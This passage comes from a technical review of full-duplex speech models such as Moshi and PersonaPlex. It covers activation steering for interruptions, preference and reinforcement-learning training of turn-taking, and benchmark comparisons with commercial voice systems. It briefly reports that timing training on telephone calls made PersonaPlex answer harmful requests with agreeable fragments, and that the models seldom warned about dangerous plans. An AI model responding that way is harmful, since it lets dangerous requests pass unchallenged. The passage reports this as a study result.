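| PersonaPlex | Correct answer | 49% | 28% | 45% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | First word named | 29% | 16% | 24% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Correct answer | 10% | 3% | 17% |

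Moshi named the first word less than half as often when it was interrupted as when it was quiet, and steering closed almost all of that gap. Most of these percentages have a standard error of four or five points, so Moshi's 35-point gain in naming the first word is far too large to be chance. Its 12-point gain in correctness is less certain. Raon-SpeechChat's correctness was higher after steering than without any interruption, which is probably at least partly chance.

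The PersonaPlex results may be slightly inflated, because Chang and colleagues tried several layers, strengths and durations on PersonaPlex and reported the combination that did best on the benchmark itself. They used the same settings for Moshi, and the paper doesn't describe a separate search on it. Moshi's improvement is therefore less likely to come from settings that happened to suit these 100 questions.

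The explanation in terms of state inertia has several steps, and Chang and colleagues didn't report all of them for Moshi.

| Step in the explanation | PersonaPlex | Moshi |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers alternate between predicting the user and predicting the model's own output | Observed | Implied, since the vector requires frames of both kinds |
| After an interruption, the change to predicting the user comes late | Observed | Not reported |
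| Interrupting the model makes it miss the first word more often | Shown by experiment | Shown by experiment |
| Adding the vector makes the change come sooner | Shown by experiment | Not reported |
| Adding the vector makes the model name the first word more often | Shown by experiment | Shown by experiment |

The 0.6-second delay was measured in PersonaPlex. Moshi probably has a similar delay, because PersonaPlex started from Moshi's weights and the same vector method worked on both. The exact length could differ, since NVIDIA's training changed PersonaPlex's turn-taking considerably.

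Even for PersonaPlex, the steering result doesn't prove that the delay causes the missed words. The vector could speed up the change and improve the answers through separate effects. Chang and colleagues have some further evidence for a causal link from the model's attention, which determines how much each frame in a transformer draws on earlier ones. Attention to the start of the question was lower in the frames after an interruption than when the model had been quiet, and steering brought it back close to the normal level.

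Chang and colleagues' experiment lacks a useful control, a random vector of the same size. Any strong push might disrupt Moshi's current sentence and so make it easier for the user's words to take effect. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, included such a control when steering the emotion in Moshi's voice. Four random vectors barely changed the emotion, while vectors built from emotional speech changed it a lot. This makes it more likely that the direction of Chang and colleagues' vector matters, but Kuli used different layers and strengths and didn't test interruptions.

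Kuli's main result suggests that a property a probe can detect may still be hard to control by steering. A probe on one of Moshi's layers could tell angry, happy and surprised speech apart 66% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. But when Kuli steered Moshi toward anger or surprise, an emotion classifier most often rated the result as happy. Only the sadness vector clearly produced the intended emotion. The vectors for the other three emotions pointed in similar directions, so adding one also added much of the others. Similarly, a simple vector may not be able to cause a switch of speaker even if a probe can predict one.

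Chang and colleagues also didn't report whether steering made the models stop talking sooner. Their benchmark measures what information the model got from an interruption, and an assistant could name the right subject even after talking over the user for two seconds. Steering might therefore help with the traveler's complaint that the assistant missed a word, without making it stop talking when interrupted.

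### When steering would help a product

Steering made almost no difference on the interruption test of Full-Duplex-Bench, which rates replies from 1 to 5. Moshi's score fell from 3.45 to 3.36 and PersonaPlex's rose from 3.34 to 3.41, changes about the size of the measurement error. Chang and colleagues point out that interruptions in that benchmark often begin with a phrase like "Hold on," which gives the model time to change state before the important words.

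So the practical benefit depends on how people interrupt. If the model misses the first half second, little is lost when the user says "Wait, sorry, can you find one after nine?", but a user who says "Marseille, not Lyon" could end up with a ticket to the wrong city. Chang and colleagues didn't measure how often real users start with the key word.

Steering also needs a detector outside the model to identify when the user begins to speak. Chang and colleagues used a simple energy-based detector, which worked with clean recordings, but they note that a noisy room or several speakers would require something more robust. Like a plain VAD, an energy-based detector would also react to coughs and backchannels.

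Adding the steering vector at random moments while the models were answering questions tested the effect of false triggers. Occasional ones did little harm, but the replies got gradually worse as false triggers became more frequent. A product that used steering would therefore bring back a familiar source of error, because a faulty speech detector could make Moshi lose track of its answer.

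## How further training changes Moshi's turn-taking

Activation steering alters Moshi for a fraction of a second and needs a speech detector to trigger it. Further training changes the weights, so its effects last through every later conversation. It also helps show which of Moshi's habits come from its architecture. If new training changes how often Moshi interrupts people while the architecture stays the same, then the architecture didn't determine that behavior. A habit that survives one round of training is weaker evidence that the architecture causes it, because training on different data might remove it.

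### Learning from conversations with users

Kyutai collected many of Moshi's mistakes by letting a large number of people talk to it freely. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers turned the transcripts into more than 150,000 *preference pairs*. Each pair contains the conversation so far, a reply that went wrong and a better one. The researchers used a text model, Mistral Large 2, to look for faults such as false statements, talking over the user and failing to answer, and a program to check the timestamps. If Moshi had cut the user off, the better reply could be the same words, starting after the user had finished. For privacy, the researchers discarded the users' recordings and used a text-to-speech model to recreate the words with their original timing.

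Of the 154,301 pairs with unique contexts, 57% involved only a timing fault, 20% only a content fault and 23% both. In the timing-only pairs, Moshi failed to answer in time in 82% and cut the user off in 18%. With real users, it seems to have stayed silent too long more often than it interrupted, which is surprising because Roy and colleagues found that it talked during about 98% of pauses in a benchmark.

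The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the original model. For each pair, the version that Wu and colleagues chose minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [R(better) − R(worse)])

R(reply) = log[P_new(reply) / P_old(reply)] / length of the reply

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.3, controls how far the model can move from its starting point. P covers only the text tokens, which include PAD, so the same loss can train Moshi in both what to say and when to say it.

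To measure talkativeness, the researchers counted the words Moshi produced before reaching 20 PAD tokens.

| Pairs used in training | Number of pairs | Words before 20 PADs |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 20.8 |
| Content faults only | 30,045 | 26.5 |
| Moshi cut the user off | 16,177 | 26.1 |
| Moshi stayed silent | 72,223 | 88.5 |
| All pairs | 154,301 | 81.2 |
| Final selection | 93,490 | 51.4 |

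The pairs about silence made Moshi more than four times as talkative, so the final selection included fewer of them. The researchers still deployed the tuned model with a "padding multiplier" of 2, a value they chose by talking to the model. People who tried it therefore experienced the combined effect of the new weights and this manual correction.

The final selection also raised Moshi's average score on three spoken question sets from 36.1% to 39.2%. Training on the silence pairs alone gave 39.4%, perhaps partly because Moshi can't get a question right if it doesn't answer.

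Wu and colleagues then used the same pairs to train a second Moshi checkpoint with a slightly different voice. Its word count rose nearly fivefold, from 19.3 to 91.3, compared with about two and a half-fold for the first checkpoint. They suspect the cause is a mismatch between the new voice and the synthetic voice in the training conversations. So two Moshi checkpoints with the same architecture and similar starting behavior can react very differently to the same training.

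Human raters found the tuned model more engaging than the original, and in conversations of about 30 seconds they also preferred its coherence and helpfulness. The results were mixed in longer conversations. The raters read transcripts instead of listening, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the timing felt natural.

### Rewarding good timing

A preference pair compares two prepared replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies and a program scores them. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, applied this to Moshi and PersonaPlex, with a separate reward for each of four situations:

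| Situation | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|
| The user pauses mid-turn | Staying silent |
| The user finishes | Starting to speak soon |
| The user talks at length | Short sounds close to where a human listener made them, and no long ones |
| The user interrupts | Speaking soon after the interruption ends |

In the second and fourth situations, a text model also scored the reply for relevance and naturalness. Without this score, a model could earn a high reward by answering quickly with nonsense.

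The researchers extracted short clips of each situation from recordings of people talking. One version of the training used the Fisher telephone calls. The other used Seamless Interaction, a 4,000-hour collection that includes actors improvising scenes, and Kyutai puts the number of clips at up to 2,000 per situation. For each clip, the model generated a group of continuations, and the software compared each one with the group:

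advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes continuations with a positive advantage more likely. For example, if most continuations start a second after the user finishes speaking and one starts after 0.2 seconds, the model shifts toward the faster one.

The table shows results on Full-Duplex-Bench for the versions trained on Seamless Interaction.

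| Measure | Moshi before | Moshi after | PersonaPlex before | PersonaPlex after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks during a pause (real recordings) | 52.8% | 46.3% | 44.4% | 35.6% |
| Takes the turn when the user finishes | 73.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Delay before a reply | 0.16 s | 0.16 s | 0.22 s | 0.09 s |
| Delay after an interruption | 1.38 s | 0.41 s | 0.27 s | 0.22 s |
| Backchannels per minute | 4.4 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |

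After further training, Moshi talked during fewer pauses and answered more finished turns. If it had simply become more talkative, it would have done both more often. The training therefore seems to have made it better at telling a pause from the end of a turn.

Ohashi and colleagues also left out one kind of clip at a time when training Moshi on Fisher. Without the pause clips, Moshi talked during 74% of pauses instead of 42%, but its reply delay fell from 0.12 to 0.05 seconds. Without the turn-taking clips, it talked during 29% of pauses and took 0.30 seconds to reply. Changing the mix of clips can therefore make the same model reply faster but talk during more pauses, or reply more slowly and talk during fewer.

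The original Moshi's 52.8% is far below the 98.0% that Roy and colleagues reported for the same kind of test. One likely reason is that Ohashi and colleagues played three seconds of silence first, because Moshi often opens with a greeting. Without that silence, the greeting could overlap the recording and count as taking the turn, so some of Moshi's apparent tendency to speak too early may come from how the test begins. Differences in voice or settings may also contribute to the gap.

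Training on the Fisher telephone calls also lowered PersonaPlex's score for handling harmful requests by about 8%. In one example, it responded to such requests with fragments like "Yeah," much as a friendly caller would. Training on Seamless Interaction didn't cause this decline, so the problem came from the Fisher conversations used to teach timing, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Telling interruptions from backchannels

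None of the four rewards trained the models to keep talking when the user says "mhm." The backchannel reward covered only the model's own acknowledgments. In *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested behavior that this omission might affect. They played a recorded interruption or backchannel while a model was answering a question and checked whether the model stopped within two seconds.

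After reinforcement learning, Moshi stopped more often for both interruptions and backchannels. Its stopping rate rose from 47.2% to 59.4% for interruptions and from 27.1% to 40.7% for backchannels.

A full-duplex model gets several chances to stop during those two seconds. If p_k is the probability that it stops at chance k, having kept talking until then, the probability S that it stops at some point is

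S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K)

The product is the probability that the model keeps talking at every chance to stop. Suppose the booking assistant has five such chances. If the traveler says "No, after nine," the assistant has a 20% probability of stopping at each one, so S = 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the traveler says "mhm," the probability is 7% at each one, so S = 1 − 0.93⁵, or 30%.

Further training could improve the response to interruptions in two ways. It could make the assistant more likely to stop for any sound, with stopping probabilities of, say, 30% and 13% at each opportunity. Or it could teach the assistant to distinguish the two sounds, with probabilities of, say, 30% and 3%.

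| Invented assistant | Stops for "No, after nine" | Stops for "mhm" | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67% | 30% | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Stops more readily | 83% | 50% | 0.96 | −0.48 |
| Distinguishes better | 83% | 14% | 2.04 | 0.06 |

The last two columns use standard measures from signal detection theory. If I is the share of interruptions that make the model stop, and B the share of backchannels that do,

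d′ = z(I) − z(B)

c = −½ × [z(I) + z(B)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two sounds better, and a lower c means it stops more readily. Both trained assistants in the example stop for 83% of interruptions, so they would score the same on a test that included only interruptions.

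Moshi's d′ was 0.53 before reinforcement learning and 0.47 after, while its c fell from 0.34 to 0. PersonaPlex's d′ went from 1.44 to 1.39 and its c from −0.82 to −1.05. The changes in d′ are well within the margin of error.

The same formula gives a different result for pauses. If we count talking at the end of a turn as correct and talking during a pause as an error, the figures from Ohashi and colleagues imply that Moshi's d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.82. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that reinforcement learning made Moshi better at telling turn ends from pauses, which the rewards covered, without changing a distinction they didn't cover.

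Hu and colleagues propose a different training method, *window likelihood*, partly because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same reward. If a model has a 2% probability of stopping for an interruption, there is only a 28% chance that 16 attempts will include both outcomes. The model would then rarely learn from its worst mistakes. Window likelihood calculates S directly from the model's stop probabilities and minimizes

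loss for an interruption = −log S

loss for a backchannel = −log(1 − S)

For an interruption, the loss is 3.9 when S is 2% but only 0.4 when S is 67%, so the worst mistakes count most.

Hu and colleagues trained four other full-duplex models this way, and all four improved on both interruptions and backchannels. After training, Lychee-FD stopped for 95.9% of interruptions, up from 85.3%, and for 12.8% of backchannels, down from 50.5%. The comparison with GRPO isn't entirely fair, because window likelihood used 8 to 16 times as many different examples and the researchers didn't tune GRPO's settings separately.

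They couldn't train Moshi this way because it has no explicit stop decision. PAD also fills the time between words, so a single PAD doesn't mean Moshi is giving up the turn. A researcher would first have to define a stop, perhaps as a certain number of PADs in a row.

Reinforcement learning also made Moshi and PersonaPlex talk more during long silences. Hu and colleagues asked each model a question, let it answer, and then supplied 100 seconds of silence. Moshi's average speech during the silence rose from 13.4 to 52.4 seconds, and PersonaPlex's from 1.4 to 40.9. PersonaPlex sometimes answered things that nobody had said. The rewards may have caused this because they favored prompt speech in short clips and did not penalize speech during long silences. Lychee-FD did the same under ordinary GRPO, but not when the researchers applied the reward only to decisions made while the model was speaking.

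### Better timing and longer delays

Further training can make Moshi take more turns but appear slower to respond. *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* describes training the male-voiced Moshi for 2,000 steps on 5,906 synthetic English clips. Given only the user's side of new conversations, Moshi took 44% of the assistant's turns in the reference version before training and 85% after. The share of its speaking time that fell within those turns also rose, from 46% to 88%. But the median delay before it spoke increased from 0.08 to 0.56 seconds.

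According to the study, this happens because delay is measured only on turns the model takes. Suppose Moshi answers four easy turns out of ten after 0.08 seconds and misses the rest. After training, it answers those four just as quickly and five harder ones after 0.6 seconds. The median delay rises from 0.08 to 0.6 seconds, even though none of the original replies became slower.

This may not account for the whole increase. If the trained model still took every turn it had taken before, those turns would make up just over half of its total. The new median could then be no higher than the slowest of those replies, so at least some of them must have already taken about half a second or become slower. Training could plausibly have slowed them, because the synthetic conversations included humanlike gaps. Comparing only the turns that both versions took would separate the two effects.

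To separate Moshi's ability to time its turns from drift, the researchers compared *free generation*, in which Moshi continues from its own output, with *teacher forcing*, in which the software gives it the correct recording of both speakers up to each frame.

| Test | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing: stops on exactly the right frame | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Free generation: stops within 240 milliseconds of the reference | 0.037 | 0.122 |
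| Free generation: starts within 240 milliseconds of the reference | 0.066 | 0.145 |

These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed and false events. The large difference between the two tests arises partly because Moshi's timing can drift from the reference. For example, if the reference assistant answers the traveler after 0.2 seconds but Moshi starts after 0.6 and uses a longer sentence, Moshi's turn ends at a different time, and its later starts and stops may shift too. With teacher forcing, the software would return Moshi to the reference timing at the next frame.

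Free generation makes Moshi look worse than it is, because a reply after 0.6 seconds can be acceptable. Teacher forcing makes it look better than it is, because the correct recording includes the assistant's own words, and a finished sentence is a strong clue that the turn is over. A high teacher-forced score shows that Moshi can recognize the right moment when everything before it is correct, but users get free generation.

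### Conversations with a different rhythm

Different training conversations can change Moshi's rhythm even without rewards. In *Effects of Dialogue Corpora Properties on Fine-Tuning a Moshi-Based Spoken Dialogue Model*, Abe, Saeki and colleagues (2026) trained four Japanese versions. All four started with 69,000 hours of lively web conversations and ended with 115 hours of travel agents advising customers. In between, one model trained on 300 hours of cleaned web conversations, one on 12 hours of formal speech, one on both, and one on neither. Each model then continued ten-second openings from travel consultations for 20 more seconds.

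| Source | Overlaps per 20 s | Total gap time per 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| Web conversations (podcasts) | 5.06 | 7.98 s |
| Travel consultations | 1.16 | 7.74 s |
| Model with no middle stage | 0.98 | 4.94 s |
| Model with formal speech | 0.84 | 6.26 s |
| Model with cleaned web conversations | 0.66 | 6.32 s |
| Model with both | 0.82 | 4.86 s |

All four models overlapped about as rarely as the travel agents and their customers, although the web collection was 600 times larger than the travel collection. This fits the idea that the last stage of training matters most for timing. But the openings also came from travel consultations, so the models may partly have been continuing the rhythm they were given. Testing the models with openings from another kind of conversation would help separate the two explanations.

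Abe and colleagues attribute the third model's slow, orderly rhythm to the cleaned web conversations. That is doubtful, because 12 hours of formal speech had nearly the same effect on gaps, and combining the two produced the shortest gaps.

*Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) had already introduced J-Moshi, a Japanese version fine-tuned on 344 hours of two-channel conversation. In February 2026, Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) released a newer Japanese version, LLM-jp-Moshi-v1, which is part of the same research as the study by Abe and colleagues. LLM-jp, the research group behind the newer version, reports that listeners rated its naturalness 3.34 out of 5, compared with 2.43 for J-Moshi and 4.51 for real recordings. NII (2026) still lists backchannels, interruptions and timing among the things to improve.

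Other training has been less successful at changing when Moshi speaks. *Reproducing Proficiency-Conditioned Dialogue Features with Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue Models* (Obi, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2026) used 1,936 hours of interviews with English learners to train three versions of Moshi, one each for beginning, intermediate and advanced speakers. In 400 interviews per version, the more advanced versions spoke faster, as more advanced learners do. But the beginner version answered sooner than the intermediate one, the reverse of the human pattern, and all three answered about equally often.

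Excessive silence was the main obstacle. When the researchers trained Moshi on full interviews, it often didn't answer at all. They therefore trained it only on the stretches from the end of each question to the end of the answer, and raised the sampling temperature to 0.95. This helped, but the models still sometimes answered late or not at all. Full interviews probably gave Moshi too many examples of PAD tokens, because the learner is silent during every question.

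### Behaviors that belong to one checkpoint

Retraining changed how often Moshi talks through pauses, how many turns it takes, how soon it responds to an interruption and how often it says "mhm." The architecture stayed the same, so the published numbers for these behaviors describe the particular checkpoints (saved sets of weights) that researchers tested, not Moshi's design, let alone full-duplex models in general.

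A checkpoint's name may not be enough to predict how Moshi will respond to silence. Hu and colleagues found that the original Moshi broke a 100-second silence in 35 of 37 conversations. In Nishi's experiment, it broke a five-minute silence in only 12 of 40. The experiments used different questions, and the voice or sampling settings may have differed. A useful report of Moshi's behavior therefore needs to include the exact checkpoint, the temperature and what happened before the measurement started.

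Some weaknesses remain after the training tried so far. Moshi still confuses interruptions with backchannels after reinforcement learning, and the versions trained on learner interviews still tend toward silence. The architecture may contribute, for instance because PAD represents both short waits between words and long waits for the user. But the reinforcement learning included no reward for talking through a user's "mhm," so it didn't test whether Moshi can learn to do this.

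A finding about one checkpoint may therefore not apply to another full-duplex model, even one with a very similar design. If OpenAI's undisclosed training rewarded waiting through pauses, GPT-Live could stay silent during pauses when Moshi would talk. A later update could change that behavior without changing the architecture.

The effects of training are more likely to carry over to other models than the numbers are. Leaving examples of pauses out of training made Moshi quicker to reply but more likely to intrude, and the same would probably happen to other models, because a pause and the end of a turn start with the same silence. The evidence for window likelihood is broader, since it improved four models that aren't based on Moshi. An outside tester can still measure d′ for a closed product by playing it interruptions and backchannels, but the result will also reflect any scaffolding that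 stops the product's speech.

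## Benchmark comparisons of Moshi with commercial voice systems

With Full-Duplex-Bench, testers can play the same recording to Moshi and to a closed product and compare what each one does. OpenAI and several research groups studying Moshi use it. Its scores measure the whole system's behavior, so a product's result depends on its turn detector and playback code as well as its model.

### How Full-Duplex-Bench works

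Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, stream a user's recorded audio to a system and record its output on the same timeline. A speech recognizer finds the start and end of each word in the output, and a program turns these times into scores. The first version covers four situations:

- *Pause handling.* The speaker pauses mid-turn, and the system should wait. There are 216 clips from Candor, a collection of natural conversations, and 137 synthetic ones.
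- *Backchannels.* In 55 clips, someone talks at length, and the system should say no more than an occasional "mhm." The researchers compare its timing with that of human listeners.
- *Turn-taking.* In 119 Candor clips, the speaker finishes, and the system should answer promptly.
- *Interruption.* In 200 synthetic clips, the user makes a new request about seven seconds after the first. GPT-4o rates the reply from 0 to 5.

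The main score is the *takeover rate*:

takeover rate = clips in which the system takes the turn / all clips

Any speech counts as taking the turn unless it is a backchannel, which must last less than a second and contain fewer than two words. "I see" therefore counts as a takeover, unlike a short "mhm". The takeover rate should be low for pauses and backchannels and high for turn-taking and interruption. A system that never stopped talking would get perfect rates on the last two, so the four scores need to be read together.

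*Latency* is the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the reply. The average includes only clips in which the system took the turn, so a system that fails to respond in difficult clips can look fast.

### Overlap, a live partner and tools

Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, added speech that arrives while the system is talking. The synthetic clips contain 200 interruptions, 99 backchannels, 100 remarks to someone else and 100 stretches of background speech in another voice. This version uses two measures of time:

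stop latency = time the system stops − time the user starts

response latency = time the system next speaks − time the user stops

A short stop latency is good after an interruption but bad in the other three situations, where the system should keep talking. GPT-4o also classifies the system's reaction from a transcript, for example as responding to the new speech or resuming the old sentence.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the recording with an automated examiner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, which plays the user. The examiner works through a list of goals, such as asking for a dinner reservation and then giving the party size, and repeats or rephrases a request until the system meets the goal. It may interrupt in its "fast" setting but waits in its "slow" one. A Gemini model scores the conversations from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated moderately with human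 scores (0.59 to 0.69).

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) tests whether voice agents can use tools when people speak with fillers, pauses and corrections, such as changing a flight's destination mid-sentence. It uses 100 recordings from 12 speakers. Moshi isn't included because it can't use tools. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 60% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Live 54%, a difference that could be chance with 100 recordings. Gemini answered faster, in 4.25 seconds on average against 6.89 for GPT-Realtime-1.5, but left 22 requests unanswered. A cascade answered every request but took 10.12 seconds on average.

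Version 3 counts any speech before the user has finished, even a backchannel, as an interruption. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) attributes its system's high interruption rate to short phrases such as "Okay, I am here" during the user's pauses. A model that learned to say "mhm" could therefore score better on version 1 and worse on version 3.

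The table gives the main results from the first two versions. The companies have since replaced the three commercial models, so those rows don't reflect their current systems. The PersonaPlex figures come from Ohashi and colleagues.

| System | Type | Talks during a natural pause | Answers a finished turn | Responds to an interruption | Resumes after a user's backchannel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
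| Moshi, 2024 | Full-duplex | 98.0% | 94.1% | 50% | 6% |
| PersonaPlex, January 2026 | Full-duplex | 44.4% | 95.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.0 Live, 2025 (superseded) | Turn-based | 31.0% | 65.5% | 33% | 93% |
| GPT-4o Realtime, December 2024 (superseded) | Turn-based | Not reported | Not reported | 78% | 70% |
| Nova Sonic, April 2025 (superseded) | Undisclosed | Not reported | Not reported | 24% | 98% |

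The benchmark papers call all these systems full-duplex, but in the first version's tests, Google's server used VAD to trigger Gemini's replies. A silence timer alone might explain Gemini's 31.0%. The natural pauses lasted 0.4 to 1 second. If their lengths were evenly spread, a timer set to 0.8 seconds, roughly Google's current default, would go off in a third of them. Google's setting in 2025 may have been different, but Gemini's better score isn't evidence that its model recognized unfinished sentences.

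### Why Moshi's pause score varies so much

Moshi's 98.0% needs even more caution. Moshi spoke in a higher proportion of pauses than of finished turns, which gives a d′ of −0.49. A negative value would mean that Moshi tends to mistake pauses for finished turns and vice versa. A measurement fault is more likely, and later tests produced very different results.

| Test | Talks during a pause | Answers a finished turn | d′ |
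|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Duplex-Bench, original | 98.0% | 94.1% | −0.49 |
| Full-Duplex-Bench with three seconds of silence first (Ohashi and colleagues) | 52.8% | 73.9% | 0.57 |
| M3-DuplexBench, English chat | 25.5% | 73.1% | 1.27 |
| TurnBench | 4.4% | 23.3% | 0.98 |

*M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open systems in English or Japanese, but no commercial products. Its English chat test uses 31 two-minute stretches from Candor, which also supplied the original benchmark's natural pauses, and includes 400 pauses and 260 changes of speaker. Fukuda, Ando and colleagues point out that the original scoring can count speech from before a pause as a takeover, while theirs counts only speech that starts during the pause or up to 0.4 seconds before it.

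Moshi also handles turns better when it has heard earlier conversation. When it received only the current turn, it answered finished turns just 2.5 percentage points more often than it spoke in pauses. When it first received up to two minutes of both sides of the conversation, the difference grew to 54.0 points. PersonaPlex's difference rose only from 62.1 to 66.9 points, so short clips exaggerate its advantage over Moshi. Moshi's tendency to open with a greeting could explain much of its improvement, because a short clip may end before the greeting does.

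*TurnBench* (Eskimez, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the voice company Sesame, tested 14 systems on 30 hours of conversation between voice actors. Three people labeled every conversation. According to the paper, full-duplex models don't expose their turn-taking decisions, so testers have to infer them from when the models speak. Moshi rarely spoke during pauses but missed over three quarters of turn endings. Gemini 3.1 Live caught 65.7% of turn endings and reacted to only 2.2% of pauses. A separate turn detector from Kyutai, the lab that made Moshi, caught 77.3% of turn endings, with false alarms in 5.9% of pauses.

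The ranking of Moshi and PersonaPlex can reverse between benchmarks. In the monologues that Peng and colleagues played to them, Moshi began speaking after 12% of the inserted 1.5-second silences and PersonaPlex after 83%. Peng and colleagues counted only new stretches of at least four words, so a model that was already talking didn't add to its score. In the original Full-Duplex-Bench, already talking could count as taking the turn.

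### GPT-Live-1 against GPT-Realtime-2.1

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-Live-1 improved on GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench. The announcement describes results for several parts of the benchmark:

- Pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels, as in version 1
- Background speech, speech to another person, backchannels and interruptions, as in version 1.5
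- Tool use with disfluent speech, as in version 3, with separate scores for the tool calls and the spoken answers
- The delay before a reply

The 30-point claim doesn't specify a version, so it can't be compared directly with any of Moshi's scores. It also doesn't show whether GPT-Live-1 improved most at waiting, stopping or replying.

The systems being compared differ in both the model and the scaffolding around it. GPT-Live-1 doesn't use the turn detector that GPT-Realtime-2.1 depends on, and OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* also describes a new inference system. In the tool-use tests, GPT-Live-1 also used a separate text model, Terra, so those scores partly measure how well Terra chooses tools.

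TurnBench shows how much the turn detector alone can affect results. With the default `server_vad`, OpenAI's Realtime service caught 95.5% of turn endings but also reacted to 52.5% of pauses. With `semantic_vad`, it caught 30.3% and reacted to 1.8%. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished turn endings from pauses, was 1.63 with the first setting and 1.58 with the second, so `semantic_vad` mainly made the service more cautious. Which setting scores higher on a benchmark would therefore depend on how the benchmark weights staying silent during pauses against replying promptly. A better test of GPT-Live-1 would compare it with GPT-Realtime-2.1 under each detector.

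The choice of benchmark matters too. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.1% on a test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. That test also combines turn-taking, pauses, interruptions and backchannels, but a 30-point gain over that score is impossible.

OpenAI says the language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. This also compares complete systems, but because the evidence comes from a real product, it suggests the gain isn't limited to benchmark clips. M3-DuplexBench, TurnBench and the two other 2026 benchmarks described below don't include GPT-Live, so they can't show how it compares with Moshi.

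### Interruptions

Some recent commercial systems handle interruptions better than Moshi, but not reliably. *DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding et al., 2026) ran 1,290 trials in English and Chinese on 12 systems. In most tests, a system passes only if it does the right thing at the right time and says something suitable. The table shows pass rates for five kinds of behavior.

| System | Type | Stops for an interruption and answers it | Interrupts the user when told to | Gives backchannels without instructions | Keeps going despite harmless user input | Interprets while the user speaks |
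|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, 2024 | Full-duplex | 26.1% | 0.0% | 13.8% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| PersonaPlex, 2026 | Full-duplex | 35.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 77.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, 2026 | Turn-based | 47.6% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Native Audio, 2025 (superseded) | Turn-based | 42.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Grok Voice, tested 2026 | Undisclosed | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

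Moshi's scores may be low partly because some trials were in Chinese and its training audio was mostly English. Even GPT-Realtime-2.1 failed more than half of the interruption trials, and Grok Voice did worse than Moshi.

In *Instruct-FD*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems can change their turn-taking when told to. The benchmark has 912 test cases in 29 scenarios and often pairs one conversation with several instructions. People chose the right action in 89.6% of cases. Overall, Gemini Live followed the instructions in 64.4%, PersonaPlex in 47.0% and Moshi in 21.1%.

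| Instruction | Moshi | PersonaPlex | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent while the user speaks | 12.8% | 66.7% | 72.4% |
| Give backchannels at suitable moments | 1.7% | 5.8% | 50.0% |
| Interrupt for a stated reason | 11.7% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Keep talking through the user's backchannels | 88.3% | 90.0% | 71.7% |
| Acknowledge the user's interruption and adapt | 12.0% | 35.8% | 86.3% |

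Moshi usually kept talking through backchannels but seldom adapted to interruptions. A system that mostly kept talking regardless of what the user said would show the same pattern. Instructions changed Moshi's behavior little, as expected, since Moshi, unlike PersonaPlex, wasn't built to take a written role prompt.

Tang and colleagues say they excluded GPT-Realtime because its API requires the user to signal an interruption explicitly. But according to OpenAI's documentation, the server detects the user's speech and cancels the reply by default. The exclusion is unfortunate because GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the best interruption score of the five systems in the DuplexAct-Bench table.

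All these systems do badly when they should interrupt the user, but Moshi and the commercial systems seem to fail for different reasons. In these trials in DuplexAct-Bench, GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 4.12 out of 5 for content, the best of the 12 systems, but it almost never spoke at the right time. Moshi scored 1.15 for content and PersonaPlex 2.05.

Peng and colleagues found a similar weakness in Moshi's and PersonaPlex's replies. They tested seven model versions, none commercial, and ran most of them 2,000 times. The models mostly spoke no more often when they heard false claims or dangerous plans than when they heard neutral sentences. The researchers then gave Moshi and PersonaPlex ten seconds of silence to reply. Moshi challenged false claims in only 14% of its replies to them, and PersonaPlex in 15%. Their replies to dangerous plans contained a warning only 4% and 7% of the time, respectively.

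Moshi often has no correction to offer, so a better turn detector wouldn't be enough to make it a useful tutor. GPT-Realtime-2.1 more often produces a suitable response, but it waits for the user to finish. GPT-Live could do better than either if it combines good timing with good content, but OpenAI's benchmark descriptions don't include a test of interrupting the user.

### Backchannels

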